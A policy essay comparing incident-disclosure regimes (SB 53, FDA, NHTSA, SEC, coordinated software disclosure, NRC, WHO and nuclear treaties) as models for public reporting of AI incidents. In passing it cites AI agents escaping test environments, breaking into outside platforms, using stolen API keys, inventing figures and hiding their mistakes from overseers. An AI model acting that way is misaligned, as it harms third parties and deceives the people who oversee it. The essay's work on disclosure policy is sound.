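Legislators can combine confidential reporting with public disclosure by delaying publication until the danger has passed, leaving out the company's name, grouping many incidents into totals, or blacking out the sensitive parts. Regulators in several fields already use one or more of these methods. Their rules differ in what is published, when, and who decides what to withhold.

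### California's yearly summary

California has chosen to publish anonymized totals. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars Cal OES from including anything in its yearly summary that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, even if publishing it would benefit the public. When Cal OES passes a report to other officials, it only has to consider those risks.

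Suppose a developer discovers on January 5, 2027, that one of its models has escaped control and injured somebody. The company files its report within 15 days, and Cal OES reviews it in February. If Cal OES issues its summaries every January 1, the incident first appears in the January 1, 2028 summary, 361 days after its discovery.

The wait could be longer. If the company discovered the incident on December 18, 2027, and reported it on January 2, 2028, the incident would miss the January 1, 2028 summary by a day and appear in the next one on January 1, 2029, 380 days after discovery. The delay could also grow because the summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and the law sets no deadline for that review. Under the 48-hour deadline that Governor Newsom's panel recommended, Cal OES would learn of the January incident up to 13 days sooner, but the summary would still appear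 361 days after discovery.

AI changes a great deal in that time. METR measures the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length at an 80% success rate doubles about every 4.2 months. Over 361 days, task length would grow about 7-fold at the slower rate and almost 17-fold at the faster one. Neither trend is certain to continue, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Even at the slower rate, an incident in which an agent worked alone for a day would reach legislators when the best agents could work alone for a week.

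Cal OES says reporting is supposed to provide "timely and accurate information", but a yearly summary comes too late for anyone who needs to change a password.

The first summary could still come in time to inform legislation. According to Jefferson Public Radio, legislators could propose new bills from December 7, 2026, so the summary may arrive while they are considering the panel's recommendations.

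### Five companies and two incidents

Cal OES has not published the number of developers that SB 53 covers. For illustration, we can assume there are five, roughly the number of American companies competing to build the most advanced models, and that together they report two incidents a year.

If Cal OES publishes only the total, readers learn that two incidents happened, which is of little use to customers or legislators. If each incident is equally likely to have happened at any of the five companies, the chance that a particular company had at least one is 1 − (4/5)², or 36%.

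The total wouldn't reveal a trend either, because rare, independent events vary a lot from year to year. If the average is two a year, the Poisson distribution, the standard model for such events, gives a 14% chance of none in a given year and a 14% chance of four or more. If the underlying rate doubled to four a year, there would still be a 24% chance of two or fewer, so legislators could see the total fall in a year when the danger had doubled.

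Cal OES could make the summary more useful by adding details, but each detail also reduces the number of companies the summary could describe. If there are five such companies, a detail that fits only half of them, such as that the model was not yet on sale, leaves two or three, and a second leaves one or two. By comparison, singling out one pilot among 100,000 would take about 17 such details.

The other four developers would find it even easier to identify the developer behind a report, because each can rule itself out. Everyone else will be able to find the possible names on New York's public list of large developers.

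These problems would shrink if companies had to report more kinds of incident. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If a lower threshold produced 40 reports a year, a doubling would be hard to mistake for chance, and Cal OES could sort the reports into four categories of about ten each. A category would identify a company only if nearly all of its incidents came from that company. A lower threshold would also give the state more information, though it wouldn't shorten the wait for the summary.

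### How the FDA lost a million incidents

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. It puts the reports in an online database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs that a device is dangerous.

From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic "alternative summary reports" instead of individual reports when a device's problems were already well known. This made sense because the agency's staff didn't need to read thousands of reports of the same problem, but the summaries went into an internal database that the public couldn't search.

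In March 2019 Christina Jewett, a reporter at Kaiser Health News, revealed that the hidden database had received reports of at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. The devices it covered included surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body. For 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while manufacturers had sent nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions to the hidden one. A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen less than 1% of the reports.

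A former FDA commissioner told Jewett he had never heard of the program. The FDA ended it that year and released the old summaries, which covered more than five million incidents over two decades. The agency also reviewed the stapler reports and in 2021 moved the staplers that surgeons use inside the body into a stricter regulatory class.

Journalists forced that review, which is decent evidence that publication changed something the confidential reports hadn't. The case also gives reason to doubt the claim that a summary is enough because experts already understand the problem. The staplers' problems were supposedly well known, but most surgeons could not find out how common they were.

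Summaries were not the main problem, and the FDA still accepts them for many malfunctions. Manufacturers now file them in the public database and state how many events each one represents. They can't use summaries for deaths or serious injuries.

### Crash reports with the story blacked out

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes individual crash reports with company names. Under its 2021 order, companies must report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a system that helps a human steer and brake, was running within 30 seconds of impact. They now have five days to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA regularly posts the reports as a spreadsheet that includes the make of car, the month, the city and the worst injury.

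A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has generally made its accounts public, while Tesla for years claimed confidentiality for nearly all of its own.

The public could therefore count Tesla's crashes but not tell whether the car or the other driver had caused them. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, of which 273 were Teslas, and newspapers immediately reported the ranking. NHTSA warned that the figures did not account for how many cars each company had on the road or how far they had driven. Tesla also learns of crashes that its rivals may miss, because its cars send crash data back automatically. An AI developer that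 searched its logs more thoroughly than others would be at the same unfair disadvantage.

The evidence on how candidly companies report under the order is mixed. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. Publicity may have made Cruise less forthcoming, but it would have had a reason to omit the dragging from a confidential report too, because state officials could take away its permission to operate, as California's did that month.

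Legislators who copied this model for AI would have to decide which items a company may withhold. Under NHTSA's list, the developer in the Oakland case could publish its name, the month and "no injuries" while withholding everything about passwords and pumps, so hospitals would not know what to fix even though the public would know whom to blame.

### Four business days, unless the attorney general objects

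In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule that makes listed companies disclose serious cyber incidents to investors. A company must publish a notice within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The notice must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response.

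A company can delay the notice for security reasons only if the US attorney general determines that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay lasts up to 30 days. The attorney general can extend it by another 30 and, in extraordinary circumstances, by 60 more. Any delay beyond 120 days requires the SEC's agreement.

AT&T used this procedure in 2024, after hackers copied the call and text records of nearly all its wireless customers. The company learned of the theft on April 19 and disclosed it on July 12, 84 days later, after the Department of Justice had approved two delays. That is a long wait for customers, but less than a quarter of the 361 days in the California example. The delay also needed approval from outside the company and would eventually have expired.

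The first months of the rule don't suggest that publicity deterred companies from reporting. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to stop using the form for incidents they had not judged material, because the number of these filings might confuse investors. Listed companies have an unusual reason to report, since investors can sue them for hiding bad news. That pressure is weaker on a company without public shareholders, such as OpenAI, whose stock-market listing has been delayed, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

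The rule would also miss most AI incidents of the kind seen in 2026, because it covers threats to a company's own systems and data. If a listed developer's agent broke into the pump supplier, the cyber incident would be the supplier's. The supplier would have to disclose it only if it was also listed and the forty wrong dose settings mattered to its investors, and they probably wouldn't.

### Software flaws and the 90-day clock

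Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and agree not to publish for a fixed period. They publish when the period ends, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the maker time to protect its customers without letting it delay publication indefinitely.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that people can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. Since July 2025, the team has also published a short notice about a week after it contacts a maker. The notice names the maker, the product and the date when the 90 days run out, but doesn't describe the flaw.

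There is some evidence that the prospect of publication speeds up repairs. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that at any given time a software vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public.

Ninety days is a more reasonable delay than a year given how quickly AI changes. At the rates above, the length of task that agents can complete would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2 in ninety days.

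A software flaw differs from an AI incident in two ways. First, the person who reports the flaw did not cause it and has nothing to hide, while an AI developer would be reporting on itself. The success of coordinated disclosure for software therefore doesn't show that AI developers would be candid if they knew the details would come out 90 days later. Coordinated disclosure would better suit outsiders, such as the researchers who reconstructed what OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki. Second, a software maker can usually remove a flaw by changing some code, while an AI developer may not know how to train a model to stop searching for passwords. The 90 days might end while the behavior continued, although pump suppliers could still have changed their passwords by then.

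### Nuclear notices, and the one that took a year

Operators of American nuclear power plants must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one, four or eight hours of a reportable event, depending on its type. The NRC generally posts a short account naming the plant on its website within days. For many events the operator must also send a longer written report within 60 days, which the NRC publishes too. If the operator later concludes that the event wasn't reportable, it can withdraw the notice, and the NRC posts the withdrawal, so reporting an event unnecessarily does the operator little harm.

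Nuclear plant operators have little chance of hiding an event, because NRC inspectors work full time at every plant. Nobody can tell how candid operators would be without those inspectors, but the system does show that a regulator can publish named reports within days and keep receiving them for decades.

Delayed publication works less well when officials can invoke security without a time limit. In March 2006 about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the Navy. The NRC judged that the leak could have started an accidental nuclear chain reaction. A 1974 law requires the agency to tell the public about significant events within 15 days. But the NRC had been withholding documents about the plant on security grounds since 2004, and the public learned of the leak in 2007 from the agency's yearly report to Congress. After members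 of Congress complained, the NRC reviewed the withheld documents and released many of them.

This case is slightly encouraging for California because a yearly report to legislators did eventually attract public attention. But the NRC's report described the leak individually, including its cause and possible consequences. SB 53 requires Cal OES to aggregate its information, so it might have reported the same leak only as one of three "loss of control" events.

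### OpenAI's own rules

No AI law had produced a public account of an incident by September 16, 2026, when OpenAI announced its own reporting system. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a way to track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment, which OpenAI defines broadly as behavior inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. The company's safety and alignment teams then assess what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and put the case on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases that need a deeper inquiry or a warning to third parties go on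 a "slow track", which has no timetable.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that a published report will cover what happened, any harm, how the company discovered the behavior and what it will do next. OpenAI also intends to publish before it has fully solved the problem. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited to combine several cases in one report.

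The six cases that came with the announcement show how much faster the new targets would be. Financial Express lists discovery dates for five of them. OpenAI discovered the most recent of those five on August 9, 27 business days before publication. It had known since July 9 about another, in which copies of a model in training hid their mistakes by inserting instructions into their own task summaries.

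One of the oldest cases resembles the incident in Oakland. An OpenAI model was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county. It searched for exposed API keys, which programs use like passwords to identify themselves to each other, and used one without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. OpenAI discovered this on May 25 and published it 114 days later. A pump supplier could have concluded from the account that it should replace its own exposed keys, even without the name of the key's owner.

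Such a case would come out much sooner if the company met its new targets. But the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slow track, which OpenAI says is for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, according to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. The deadlines therefore mostly cover incidents that stayed inside the company, and the people outside it who most need to know have no date to count on. The slow track might not be slow in practice, since OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack within about a day, but its silence about the German wiki is less reassuring.

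OpenAI's staff also decide which cases qualify, so readers can't tell whether the six are typical. In the August case, the company counted 27 summaries that the unreleased model had altered, but readers can't tell how common the alterations were unless they know how many summaries the company checked.

OpenAI has said it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and that it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened, according to the same article, so they too could benefit from being prompted to disclose sooner.

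Two months later OpenAI gave up some of this control. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. Among other things, they will check whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions.

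Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may say so. These terms are better than NHTSA's, under which the company withholds its account of the incident and readers see only a blank. But they cover a four-month pilot at one company, and thezvi argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

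### Who sorts the reports?

All of these designs require somebody to decide which incidents need a fast public notice, which can wait and which should be published only as part of a total. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53 lists this triage among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks "for years to come", along with which companies to cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. One of the report's writers has since moved to Cal OES. Ziosi and colleagues also expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, which would make triage harder.

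According to the same report, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. That is a good argument for triage over a single yearly total, because a total of two incidents provides little evidence. SB 53 leaves Cal OES free to do some of this sorting and to issue its own warnings about the most urgent reports, but the reporting section doesn't specify how or how quickly to choose them.

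### Which designs keep what

| Design | What the public gets | When | Who decides what to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's yearly summary | Totals without names, if the state releases the summary | Up to about a year after discovery | Cal OES, within limits in the law |
| FDA's alternative summaries (ended in 2019) | Nothing in the searchable database | Not until 2019 | The FDA |
| NHTSA's crash reports | Company name and basic facts, sometimes without the story | Usually within weeks or months | The company requests it for three items |
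| SEC's cyber notices | Company name, scope and likely effect | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | The company; only the attorney general can grant a security delay |
| Project Zero's software disclosures | A short notice, then full details | About a week, then 90 days or more | The researchers who found the flaw |
| NRC's event notices | Plant name and a short account | Usually within days | The NRC |
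| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's account of the cases it selects | Targets of 6 or 12 business days; none on the slow track | OpenAI |

The NRC's and the SEC's notices attract public attention because they name the company while the event is still news. Companies seem fairly candid in them too, but that is because they face inspectors and investors who can sue. AI developers face little pressure from either, so a state that copied only the notices might receive fewer reports. NHTSA's spreadsheet attracts attention but produces little understanding, and companies have been less than candid in it at least once.

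Judging by the number of reports, reporting stayed candid under the FDA's summaries, but the summaries drew almost no public attention. SB 53's summary would probably have the same result as long as it stayed vague. If Cal OES made it detailed enough to be useful while there were only two incidents a year, the summary might produce neither candor nor public attention. A developer would expect its rivals and the press to recognize its incident, which weakens the promise of anonymity, and the incident could be up to a year old by the time they read about it.

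OpenAI's framework can draw attention to the cases the company selects. It probably encourages candor inside the company, since any employee can raise a case, but OpenAI does not have to account to outsiders for the cases it leaves out.

Coordinated disclosure comes closest to combining the two, though nobody has tried it on companies that report their own failures. In the Oakland case, Cal OES could issue a notice about a week after receiving the report, naming the developer and advising medical suppliers to replace exposed passwords. Ninety days later, it could publish how the agent got in. If the developer thought that was too soon, it could ask an official outside the company for more time, as AT&T did. Developers would still not want to be named, and some might file fewer reports as a result. If Cal OES left the name out of the notice, suppliers would still know what to do, but some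 of the deterrence would be lost.

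## How do confidential notifications between governments become public alerts?

Most of the rules American regulators use assume that the authority and the people at risk are in the same country. If the forty pumps had been on their way to hospitals in Canada and Ghana, Cal OES could have posted a public notice, but it would have had no duty to show either government the underlying report. Infections and radiation also cross borders, and governments have agreed by treaty to notify each other about both, usually in confidence at first. Other rules determine when the public hears about the danger.

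### From a notification to an outbreak notice

The International Health Regulations are a legally binding agreement among 196 countries, including every member of the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces the current text of the regulations.

A country must notify WHO within 24 hours if an outbreak on its territory meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk of international spread, or there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. It must always report smallpox, SARS, wild polio and new subtypes of human influenza. An outbreak can therefore qualify because of its possible future effects, whereas an incident under SB 53 mostly qualifies only after someone has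 died or been injured.

Once national officials know of an urgent event, the country has up to 48 hours to assess it, and the 24 hours begin when the assessment is complete. A ministry that delays its assessment therefore also delays its deadline, much as an AI company in California might by arguing about when it "discovered" an incident.

WHO can use reports from other sources, such as journalists, doctors and foreign governments, without waiting for the affected country to notify it, but it must ask that country to verify them before it acts. The country then has 24 hours to reply and provide whatever information is available. Other countries should also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, if they find evidence of a danger elsewhere, such as a traveler who arrives infected. WHO may therefore learn of an outbreak even if the government concerned hides it.

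Governments usually hear from WHO before the public does. WHO posts alerts on its Event Information Site, a restricted website for the office in each country that handles these messages. If the facts came from the affected country's own notification, Article 11 of the Regulations forbids WHO to make them generally available even to other governments, unless the country agrees or one of these conditions holds:

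- WHO has declared an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally.
- Control measures are unlikely to work because of the nature of the disease, or the country can't carry them out.
- International travel or trade needs immediate controls.

WHO must consult the country before it releases the information, but it doesn't need the country's consent.

The rule for telling the public is stricter. WHO may publish what a country has told it only after sharing it with other governments, and only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account. Read literally, this rule means 196 governments could know about an outbreak that stays secret from everyone else as long as nobody leaks it. The Regulations don't similarly restrict publishing what WHO learns from journalists or local doctors. A government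 that reports promptly therefore gets more secrecy than one whose outbreak WHO discovers through other sources, which is presumably part of what governments get in return for reporting.

The public version is a Disease Outbreak News notice. *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* (Lata, Duque and colleagues, 2024) describes how WHO staff choose which events get one. They consider whether the country needs international help, whether the public is likely to be interested, whether the news is already out and whether an authoritative account is needed. Generally an event must meet only some of these criteria, so WHO seems to publish a little more readily than the text of Article 11 suggests. The notice can leave out details from the restricted alert, such as descriptions of patients that might identify them when an outbreak has very few cases. Cal OES will have the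 same problem if it summarizes two incidents.

WHO published 3,022 of these notices between 1996 and 2022, with a median of 111 a year. Between 2018 and 2022, the web page received more than 2.6 million visits a year on average. Publication is a routine part of the system, and countries have kept taking part for decades, though their participation doesn't show how many outbreaks they failed to report.

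WHO's formal alarm for the most serious events is the "public health emergency of international concern", which was its highest level of alert until September 2025. The Director-General declares it after consulting the affected country and a committee of independent experts, but the country can't veto it. The declaration comes with recommendations that governments don't have to follow.

An outbreak in Tanzania in January 2025 followed the usual order, except that the country's own notification didn't come first. According to WHO (2025), sources inside the country told it on January 10 that six people seemed to have caught Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, and that five of them had died. WHO alerted governments on the restricted site on January 13 and the public on January 14, calling the outbreak "suspected". Tanzania's president declared an outbreak on January 20, after laboratories had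 confirmed one case. Another 25 suspected cases tested negative. WHO published six days before the government did, while much of the evidence was still uncertain, and described that uncertainty.

### What changed in September 2025

Amendments to the Regulations took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025. Four countries that had rejected an earlier set had an extra year. The United States rejected the new amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

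The amendments make WHO's duty to share somewhat stronger. If a country refuses WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak, WHO *should* now share what it knows with other governments when the risk is large enough. The earlier wording was *may*. Countries also *should* now keep WHO informed about events that are too poorly understood to require notification. The amendments add a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.

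Article 11 is almost unchanged. The conditions for telling other governments now mention the new alert level, and the condition for telling the public is the same. Governments could have let WHO publish without these restrictions after COVID-19, but they didn't.

### Wuhan, December 31 to January 5

On December 30, 2019, the health commission in Wuhan, China, sent two urgent notices to local hospitals about pneumonia cases with no known cause. The next morning a Chinese business publication reported on one of them. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by WHO's member states, WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes that same day. Health officials in Taiwan saw the news and emailed WHO. A machine translation of the article appeared on ProMED, a public website for disease reports, where WHO's monitoring system found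 it. The Wuhan commission also issued a public bulletin, which WHO's office in China noticed.

None of these was a confidential notification from the Chinese government. All three depended on something that was already public.

WHO asked China for more information on January 1, and Chinese officials provided it on January 3. According to the Panel, WHO formally requested verification that same day, January 3. China therefore met the 24-hour deadline only if it ran from the formal request rather than from January 1.

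WHO's restricted channel was not much faster than its public one. According to the timeline WHO (2020) later published, it told a network of outbreak specialists on January 2, tweeted about the cases on January 4, and posted an alert for governments on January 5, the same day as its first formal public notice.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called WHO's early alerts "rapid and assiduous" but criticized the system that produced them. It argued that news and scientific data now travel almost instantly, while the Regulations slow information down with "step-by-step confidentiality and verification requirements". The Panel recommended that WHO be able to publish information about possible pandemics immediately, without any government's prior approval. It also wanted WHO to have short-notice access to outbreak sites, since international experts could visit only with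 the country's permission.

The power to publish could have brought WHO's public notice forward by up to five days, but the Wuhan bulletin was already public on December 31. WHO also didn't have some of the most useful facts, including the virus's genome. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced nearly all of it by January 2, but no sequence became public until January 11. On January 14 WHO tweeted that Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission", and on January 20 Chinese experts confirmed on television that people were infecting each other. Access to Wuhan might have helped more, though it is hard to imagine any government in that position letting inspectors in within days.

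The Panel thought that WHO could also have used the facts it had to advise countries to assume that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. That advice would have revealed nothing confidential.

The emergency declaration took longer still. The expert committee met on January 22 and 23 and split evenly. Several members thought they didn't know enough for a decision that allowed only an emergency or no emergency, with no intermediate warning. WHO declared an emergency on January 30, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. (The 2025 amendments added an alert level above this one, and the committee had wanted one below it.)

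Most governments then did very little. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month", even though WHO had already publicly issued its highest alert. Many acted only in March, after WHO had begun to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations at the time. The word may have helped because people understood it, but hospitals in many countries were full by then, so it is hard to tell how much difference the word made. Either way, most of the delay came after the information was public, so confidentiality did harm but was only a small part of what went wrong.

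Governments also have reasons to keep quiet, and rules about publication don't remove them. The Panel found that public health officials at every level saw only disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. An AI company would have a similar reason to keep quiet if reporting first put it at the top of a newspaper's list of offenders.

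### When a government does not answer

In September 2019, WHO publicly complained that Tanzania was withholding information about a possible Ebola outbreak. The disease had killed more than 2,000 people in the neighboring Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Tanzania had never reported a case.

Global & Disaster Medicine's *The WHO is getting nervous about Ebola in Tanzania* reproduces part of WHO's statement. On September 10, WHO received unofficial reports that a person with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, and that officials had quarantined the person's contacts. WHO immediately asked the government to verify this. The next day it heard, again unofficially, that the patient's laboratory test was positive.

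On September 12, WHO (2019) announced that it was looking into a rumor about a death from "an unknown illness" in Tanzania. It had by then received an unofficial report of a positive Ebola test, but the announcement didn't mention Ebola, so a doctor in Dar es Salaam who read it would not have learned what to look for.

Tanzania replied formally on September 14 that it had no cases of Ebola. According to a release WHO (2019) issued four days later, Tanzania didn't indicate what had made the patients ill and wasn't considering a second round of tests at another laboratory, which WHO routinely recommends. On September 19 WHO heard that one of the dead patient's contacts was sick in hospital, and Tanzania denied that too.

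On September 21, 11 days after its first request, WHO published a full account. It listed the unofficial reports, said it had not received the details it had asked for "despite several requests", and rated the risk to Tanzania and the region as high, according to *WHO pushes Tanzania on suspected Ebola cases* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. WHO very rarely criticizes a country by name, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Concerns raised about possible Ebola cases in Tanzania* noted, citing Al Jazeera.

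It is not clear that the rebuke worked. Tanzania's government summoned WHO's representative to complain and kept denying that it had any cases. Nobody has publicly confirmed one since. The government was also under pressure before WHO said anything, because the American health secretary had called on Tanzania to release its laboratory results and the director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had visited the country.

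The statement was still useful to other countries. Kenya and Uganda could strengthen border checks whether or not Tanzania gave in, and travelers and doctors could decide how seriously to take the reports. WHO could not fine Tanzania, or send in inspectors without its permission. It could only publish what it knew, and it could do so because the information had come from sources other than the Tanzanian government, which wanted it kept quiet.

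### After Chernobyl

Branswell (2021) reported in *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* that the Independent Panel hoped COVID-19 would be a "Chernobyl moment" for pandemic preparedness. The Chernobyl disaster led governments to agree on a treaty within five months.

A reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government didn't warn other countries. On April 28, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometers away. The Swedes ruled out a leak at their own plant and asked Moscow, which at first denied that anything had happened. At about nine that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, a Soviet newsreader read out a few sentences about an accident.

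The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted on September 26, 1986, applies when an accident has released or is likely to release radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The country responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries that might be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply any data that would help others limit the damage. The IAEA must pass the notification on to other governments.

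The convention's rule on secrecy is nearly the reverse of the Health Regulations' rule for diseases, under which WHO needs a listed reason to end secrecy. Under the convention, anyone who receives the technical information may use it without restriction unless the notifying country provides it in confidence.

Governments exchange these messages through an IAEA website called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. Only official contact points can post or read alerts there. The IAEA runs a separate public site for events that countries have agreed to publicize. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, governments asked the IAEA to publish its own analysis of nuclear emergencies and their likely consequences. Legislators have not asked Cal OES or the AI Office to do the equivalent for AI.

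The notification duty has a gap because it applies only to significant releases. In the autumn of 2017, laboratories across Europe detected traces of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that doesn't occur naturally in the air. The IAEA asked its members whether they knew of a source, and none admitted to one. Scientists who traced the winds back pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to be dangerous, so even if the scientists were right, Russia could have argued that the release wasn't significant enough to report.

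### A public scale and a restricted database

Most people can't interpret a radiation measurement, so in 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents at level 7. The IAEA asks countries to report any event at level 2 or above, ideally within 24 hours, for posting on its public site.

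The scale also covers near misses. An event can reach level 3 without any release if nearly all the plant's safety layers failed. If regulators had a similar scale for AI, they could rate the forty pumps by what remained between the wrong doses and a patient, which was one observant technician. That would be more informative than rating them by whether anybody was hurt.

Countries rate their own nuclear accidents, and the ratings depend on the facts available to the people assigning them. Japan provisionally rated Fukushima at level 4 on March 12, 2011, the day after the earthquake, then raised it to 5 on March 18 and to 7 on April 12. The public rating was too low for a month, even though foreign governments were making their own estimates and some told their citizens to stay much farther from the plant than Japan did. Japan could at least raise its rating in stages, while WHO's committee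 had no such option in January 2020.

Regulators use another system to learn from events that don't need an urgent alert. The Nuclear Energy Agency began collecting reports on safety problems at reactors in 1980, and the IAEA joined a few years later. Their International Reporting System for Operating Experience contains several thousand reports that regulators have volunteered about what went wrong and why. The public can't read these reports, but about every three years the two agencies publish a summary of the main lessons, generally without naming the plants.

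This is close to the confidential system the Institute of Medicine wanted for hospitals. The public summaries are late and dry, and few people outside the industry read them, but the full reports go to those who can use them, including regulators of similar reactors in other countries. Because more than 400 reactors operate worldwide, a summary can also describe a pump failure at "one plant" without identifying it, an advantage that an AI version would lack.

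### What the two systems have that AI lacks

Both systems put a duty on governments. Each also has an organization that can ask about unofficial reports, written rules for releasing information, and some kind of public alert level, but little of this exists for AI.

| | Disease | Nuclear accidents | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on governments to notify | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | "Forthwith", if another country could be at risk | No worldwide duty; EU members must notify the Commission about high-risk systems |
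| Unofficial sources | WHO may use them, and the country must answer within 24 hours | The IAEA asks in practice, but the convention sets no deadline for answering | The OECD collects news reports but cannot require an answer |
| Conditions for release | Listed in Article 11 | Technical information is free to use unless the country provides it in confidence | No international rule |
| Public scale | An international emergency, with a pandemic emergency above it since 2025 | Levels 1 to 7 | None in general use |

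The right to use unofficial sources seems to have mattered most. The outside world did not first hear of the danger from an official notification in any of the four main cases here. A news story revealed the Wuhan cases, unofficial sources reported both Tanzanian ones, and a Swedish alarm exposed Chernobyl. These cases can't show that notification duties are useless, since they are famous partly because the official channel failed or was slow, and an outbreak that a country reports on time attracts less attention. The duty also gives WHO grounds to complain when a country doesn't respond, as it could about Tanzania in 2019 because Tanzania had promised to answer.

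A treaty on AI would probably have to follow the nuclear convention in deciding which government must notify the others. The Health Regulations make each country responsible for events on its own territory. But if a company in Oakland runs an agent on servers in Virginia and the agent breaks into a hospital supplier in Toronto, the incident could be said to have happened in any of the three places. The nuclear convention covers the activities of companies under a country's "jurisdiction or control", so the equivalent duty for AI would fall on the United States.

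A government that stayed silent about an AI incident would also be harder to catch. Sweden detected fallout from Chernobyl without Soviet help, and Thailand found the new coronavirus in a traveler from Wuhan on January 13, 2020, without access to Chinese hospitals. An AI agent leaves traces mostly in the logs of its developer and its victim. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but nobody was monitoring the dormant German wiki.

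### Who receives AI reports now

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is the closest equivalent to WHO's monitoring of the news. It is a public website on which software collects news articles about harm from AI and groups them into events. Its entry on the July attack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, consists of a short AI-written summary, labels for the type of harm, and a list of articles. A disclaimer warns readers not to report the information as the official view of the OECD or its members.

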